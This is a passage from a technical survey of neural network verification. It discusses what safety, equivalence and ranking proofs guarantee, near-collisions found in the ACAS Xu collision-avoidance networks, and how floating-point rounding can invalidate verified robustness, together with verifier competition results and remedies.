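Setting inputs aside for the final score takes little extra time or data. Comparing ten candidates on 100 inputs each takes 1,000 queries. Another 1,000 queries on the winner, using the inputs set aside, give a score with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. With a limit of five minutes per query, this final scoring takes at most 83 hours on one machine, and usually less because many queries finish early. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, for example, each have 10,000 images, which is more than enough for both steps.

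If computing time is scarce, shortening the time limit per query may be better than using fewer inputs. Kaulen and colleagues cut their limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds and got the same Pareto fronts. For one training method at ε = 2/255, this reduced the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours. A developer could use some of the time saved to verify a larger selection set, which would make the ranking more reliable.

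Fast bounds that never split a ReLU are a rougher guide. Kaulen and colleagues compared the rankings from these bounds with those from full verification and found an average rank correlation of 0.76, with individual results ranging from 0.33 to 1. They compared only networks already on a front, so the fast bounds might be better at rejecting poor candidates from a wider pool.

Results on the second set are a fair estimate only for inputs from the same source. Jordan found that networks trained with different seeds vary more in accuracy when the data changes. Among 1,000 ImageNet networks, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 points on sketches. A frost detector chosen using pictures from one season may therefore need to be checked again on pictures from another, and possibly the seed will need to be chosen again.

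## What is guaranteed about the network that is kept

After filtering, ranking or shrinking networks, a developer is left with one network or ensemble to deploy. The word "verified" can refer to three quite different results here.

A safety proof shows that a network never breaks a stated rule anywhere in a stated region of inputs. An equivalence proof shows that a smaller network gives the same output as a larger one throughout a region. A ranking score puts candidates in order, and although a verifier may compute it from many small proofs, those proofs don't combine into a guarantee about the top-ranked network. Only a safety proof guarantees safe behaviour, and only for the rule and region it covers.

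| Method | What the developer knows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting controllers that break a rule | The network obeys the rule throughout the region, if every query returned UNSAT | Anything the rules don't mention |
| Pruning, then verifying | The pruned network obeys each rule that the verifier proved again | Anything the rules don't mention, including new differences from the original |
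| Removing redundant neurons | The smaller network matches the original | Every fault of the original |
| Removing nearly redundant neurons | The outputs differ from the original's by at most a stated amount | The original's faults, and any decision that was nearly tied |
| Certified robustness | The label can't change near each certified input | The label itself, and all other inputs |
| Uniqueness score | The verifier found few errors shared with other members | Errors the network makes alone or away from the tested points |
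| Disagreement score | The outputs stay close to those of the other networks | A mistake that all the networks share |

Combining networks can also void a guarantee, as with the cascades that gave false certificates although every member's certificate was correct.

A proof that a network obeys a safety rule is only useful if the rule is well chosen. Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. One required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Of the 36 networks they tested, 35 broke this rule, but the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. Rejecting every network that broke the rule would have discarded those 35 unnecessarily. Leaving out a rule that matters is more dangerous because no query will reveal the omission.

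### A smaller copy keeps the original's faults

A small network that is equivalent to a large one shares its faults as well as its proven properties. Katz and colleagues found a fault in the network used for encounters in which the previous advice was "weak left" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for another 100 seconds. With that much time left, the network should advise "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn when the other aircraft is behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction, and both are travelling at 600 to 1,200 feet per second.

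After about 11 hours, the verifier returned SAT and gave an input for which some other advice had the best score. On that input, the network's advice conflicts with the lookup table that the network was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it.

If a developer shrinks this network and proves the smaller one equivalent on every possible input, the smaller one gives the same five scores at the input that the verifier found. It therefore gives the same wrong advice and breaks the same rule. Removing neurons that affect the scores but never which advice is chosen doesn't fix the fault either. Gokulanathan and colleagues removed dead neurons from all 45 of these networks, so their smaller version of this one almost certainly has the fault.

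If the equivalence proof covers only part of the input space, the smaller network may behave differently elsewhere, for better or worse. Retraining the smaller network voids the proof. It therefore makes sense to repair a network first, then verify it, and shrink it last.

### When a small change flips a decision

A proof that allows small changes in the outputs does not guarantee that the smaller network will make the same decisions. The aircraft system follows the advice with the lowest score. Suppose the original network gives "clear of conflict" a score of 0.50 and "weak left" a score of 0.53, and a verifier has proved that each of the smaller network's scores is within 0.02 of the original. The smaller network could then give scores of 0.52 and 0.51, and the aircraft would turn.

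The effect can last beyond that decision, because the previous advice determines which of the 45 networks runs next. The smaller system could then run a different sequence of networks from the original, and the proved bound of 0.02 does not limit how far apart their flight paths end up.

A developer can still carry a rule over to the kept network by proving it for the original with a margin. If the rule limits a score to 1,500 and the two networks' scores can differ by up to 10, the verifier has to prove that the original's score never exceeds 1,490. A rule that compares two scores needs twice the margin, as in the 2τ rule.

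### From one decision to a whole encounter

Most of the rules in this field concern a single decision, but a controller makes a sequence of decisions, each of which changes what it observes next. A network can therefore obey every single-decision rule and still steer an aircraft into a collision with another.

Katz and colleagues verified on 42 networks that the collision-avoidance system never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The rule they proved covers aircraft that are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and flying at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second, so they meet in under a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move an aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet. Whether they collide therefore depends almost entirely on earlier advice, which the rule doesn't cover.

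The robot study checked some sequences of decisions, but only turns on the spot. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole encounters for the aircraft networks. (The "compression" in the title is the replacement of a lookup table of more than two gigabytes by neural networks that need less than three megabytes. Bak and Tran checked the original, unpruned networks.)

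The task is designed to be as easy as possible for the system. The other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the system's own aircraft follows all advice exactly and immediately. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. It counts as a near-collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

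Bak and Tran avoided reasoning about the inside of the networks by rounding the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each decision. A network then has only finitely many possible inputs, and a program can run it on each one. The search works backwards:

1. Divide all possible near-collisions into small groups. The first attempt had 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each group, compute where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each possible piece of advice.
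3. Run the networks on those earlier positions and keep only the ones where the system would really have given that advice.
4. Repeat until no earlier positions remain, which proves the group unreachable, or until the aircraft are far enough apart to be a valid start.

If the search reaches a valid start, Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. They make the grid finer and search again if the aircraft miss each other in the replay.

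The first attempt usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and it also happened with the original networks. In one encounter, a fast aircraft approached a slow one, and the system advised a turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range, but by then it was too late. In a second, more worrying encounter, the system's own aircraft was already moving out of the path of an aircraft behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In a third, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers.

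Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounded inputs could not reach a near-collision when the system's own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and does not apply to the original networks. They found a near-collision with the original networks at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

Random simulation would have missed most of this. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and each batch contained about 17 near-collisions. The system's own aircraft flew at 452 feet per second or less in all of these near-collisions, while the backward search found a case at 882. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, only about one batch in 14 contained a near-collision.

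The proof assumes perfect sensors and obedient pilots. A failure under these ideal conditions is a real fault, but a system that is safe under them may not be safe when sensors are noisy or an aircraft turns. The proof also checks for near-collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks.

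Still, this kind of search could be a useful filter for controllers with few inputs. It only needs to run the network, so the network's size and type matter little, and it can find a faulty candidate quickly. A developer could deploy the rounding step along with the network, so that the proof applies to the system in use. Bak and Tran expect the rounding to make control slightly worse.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

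Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over exact numbers, but the deployed network usually runs in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to about seven significant digits. In this format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the processor adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Different software libraries and processors add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

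Rounding can break even very simple properties. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, which some networks use in place of ReLU. It computes x/(|x| + 1), which should never fall as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

Equivalence proofs have the same weakness. Folding an always-on neuron into the next layer replaces two rounded calculations with a different one, so the smaller network's outputs can differ from the original's in the last few digits. This difference can change a decision when the original outputs were almost exactly tied.

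Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can use rounding to break a robustness proof. They worked with small image classifiers and MIPVerify, a complete verifier. For each test image, they:

1. darkened the image until the verifier could only just prove it robust;
2. used the verifier to find the image in its ε-ball on which the correct label had the smallest lead;
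3. made tiny random changes to that image, of at most one five-millionth of the brightness range at a time, and kept those that reduced the lead.

The attack was tested on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five standard ways of computing the network's convolutional layers. In 82 of the 320 cases, it found an image inside the ε-ball that the network mislabelled, although the verifier had "proved" that none existed. It succeeded in 16 of 160 cases on digits and 66 of 160 on small photographs. It was most successful against Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, where it broke half of the proofs.

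These images were deliberately as close to the limit as possible, so the 26% success rate is weak evidence of how often rounding matters for ordinary images. Manino and colleagues found some evidence that it rarely does. They took 208 queries from the verification competition that had known counterexamples and translated the networks into C code, which fixes the order of every operation. A counterexample still worked for 206 of the queries.

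An attacker who supplies the network can do much more damage. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron that never turns on in exact arithmetic but turns on because of rounding errors. Later layers can multiply the tiny result by ten million. A fast verifier called CROWN certified this network as robust, but Jia and Rinard found inputs that changed its label under all five ways of computing its output.

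### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

SAT answers had the same problem in the 2025 verifier competition. Kaulen and colleagues report that some counterexamples broke a rule on one machine but not on another, so the organisers scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed the limit by up to 0.000001. The second scoring counts more UNSAT answers as errors because it accepts more counterexamples.

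| Verifier | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers under either rule. CORA's count rose by 18 and NeuralSAT's by 12, exactly as many as each got wrong on the queries with planted counterexamples. Those were real errors, so the scoring without a tolerance had probably let them through.

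But a tolerance can also make a correct answer look wrong. Suppose Q is "the output is at least 5" and the highest possible output is 4.9999995. No counterexample exists, so UNSAT is correct, but an input that produces 4.9999995 would count as a counterexample under the tolerance.

The organisers of the 2026 competition tried to avoid both problems. Under the rule Ladner and colleagues describe, the input has to meet P exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the limit by at most 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to mark another verifier's UNSAT answer as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule can settle the closest cases for every machine.

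### Verifying the program instead of the formula

A developer could avoid the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic by verifying the code that will run. General software verifiers can already analyze C programs that use floating-point numbers. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small programs, from single functions to whole networks, whose correct answers were known in advance. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

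On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and no answer for the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also reported 121 faults that didn't exist. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help develop, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Only PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring faulty programs safe, which it did ten times.

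The tools did best on single layers, with an average success rate of 42%. On controllers with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, only CBMC solved anything, with 80 correct answers out of 296. The robot policies are smaller, with two layers of 16, so a software verifier might be able to check some of their single-decision rules. The tools cannot verify most of the networks in the ensemble and pruning studies. ESBMC's 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, while the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and none wrong, so progress has been uneven.

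### Remedies and their limits

The easiest protection against rounding errors is a safety margin. A developer who needs robustness at ε = 0.1 can verify at 0.101, or require the correct label to lead by at least 0.01 throughout the ball. In Jia and Rinard's attacks, the largest lead that the random changes overturned was 0.00032, so a required lead of 0.01 would probably have stopped them all. Jia and Rinard warn that a margin still doesn't prove robustness, because a network with extreme weights can amplify rounding errors by any amount. This is a serious problem when the network comes from an untrusted source, but less serious for a developer who trained the candidates and can inspect their weights.

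A verifier can also allow for rounding by always rounding its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up. The ranges then cover every result that the rounded calculation could give. PyRAT's developers say that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic. But such a proof holds only if the network is computed the way the verifier assumed. Switching to Winograd convolution or to a chip with lower precision can invalidate it.

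Another option is to make the deployed arithmetic exact. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and the accumulated error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. Every machine then gets the same answer, and the verifier can analyze that exact calculation. This requires a network with coarse weights and neuron values, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers know much less about training such networks to be robust. Solving the original network's queries in exact arithmetic is also possible in principle, but it would be slow, and no deep learning library they knew of runs networks exactly.

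Rounding affects the verifier too. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers in theirs because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Their program measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 0.000001. They wrote that this increased their confidence but did not guarantee soundness.

A developer can check the final candidate with a second, independently written verifier. In the 2026 competition, the second- and third-place tools, Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no recorded wrong answers, so either would be a reasonable check on α,β-CROWN. But this means only that no other tool produced a valid counterexample to their UNSAT answers, and verifiers that use similar methods could all miss the same counterexample.

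A written proof of each UNSAT answer would be a stronger check, and Marabou can already produce such proofs in some settings. Katz and colleagues proposed them in 2017, and the competition's organisers still call requiring them a long-term goal. A checked proof would rule out most bugs in the verifier, which is important because the filter keeps only candidates with UNSAT answers. The developer would still need a margin for rounding, unless the proof also covered the arithmetic of the deployed network.
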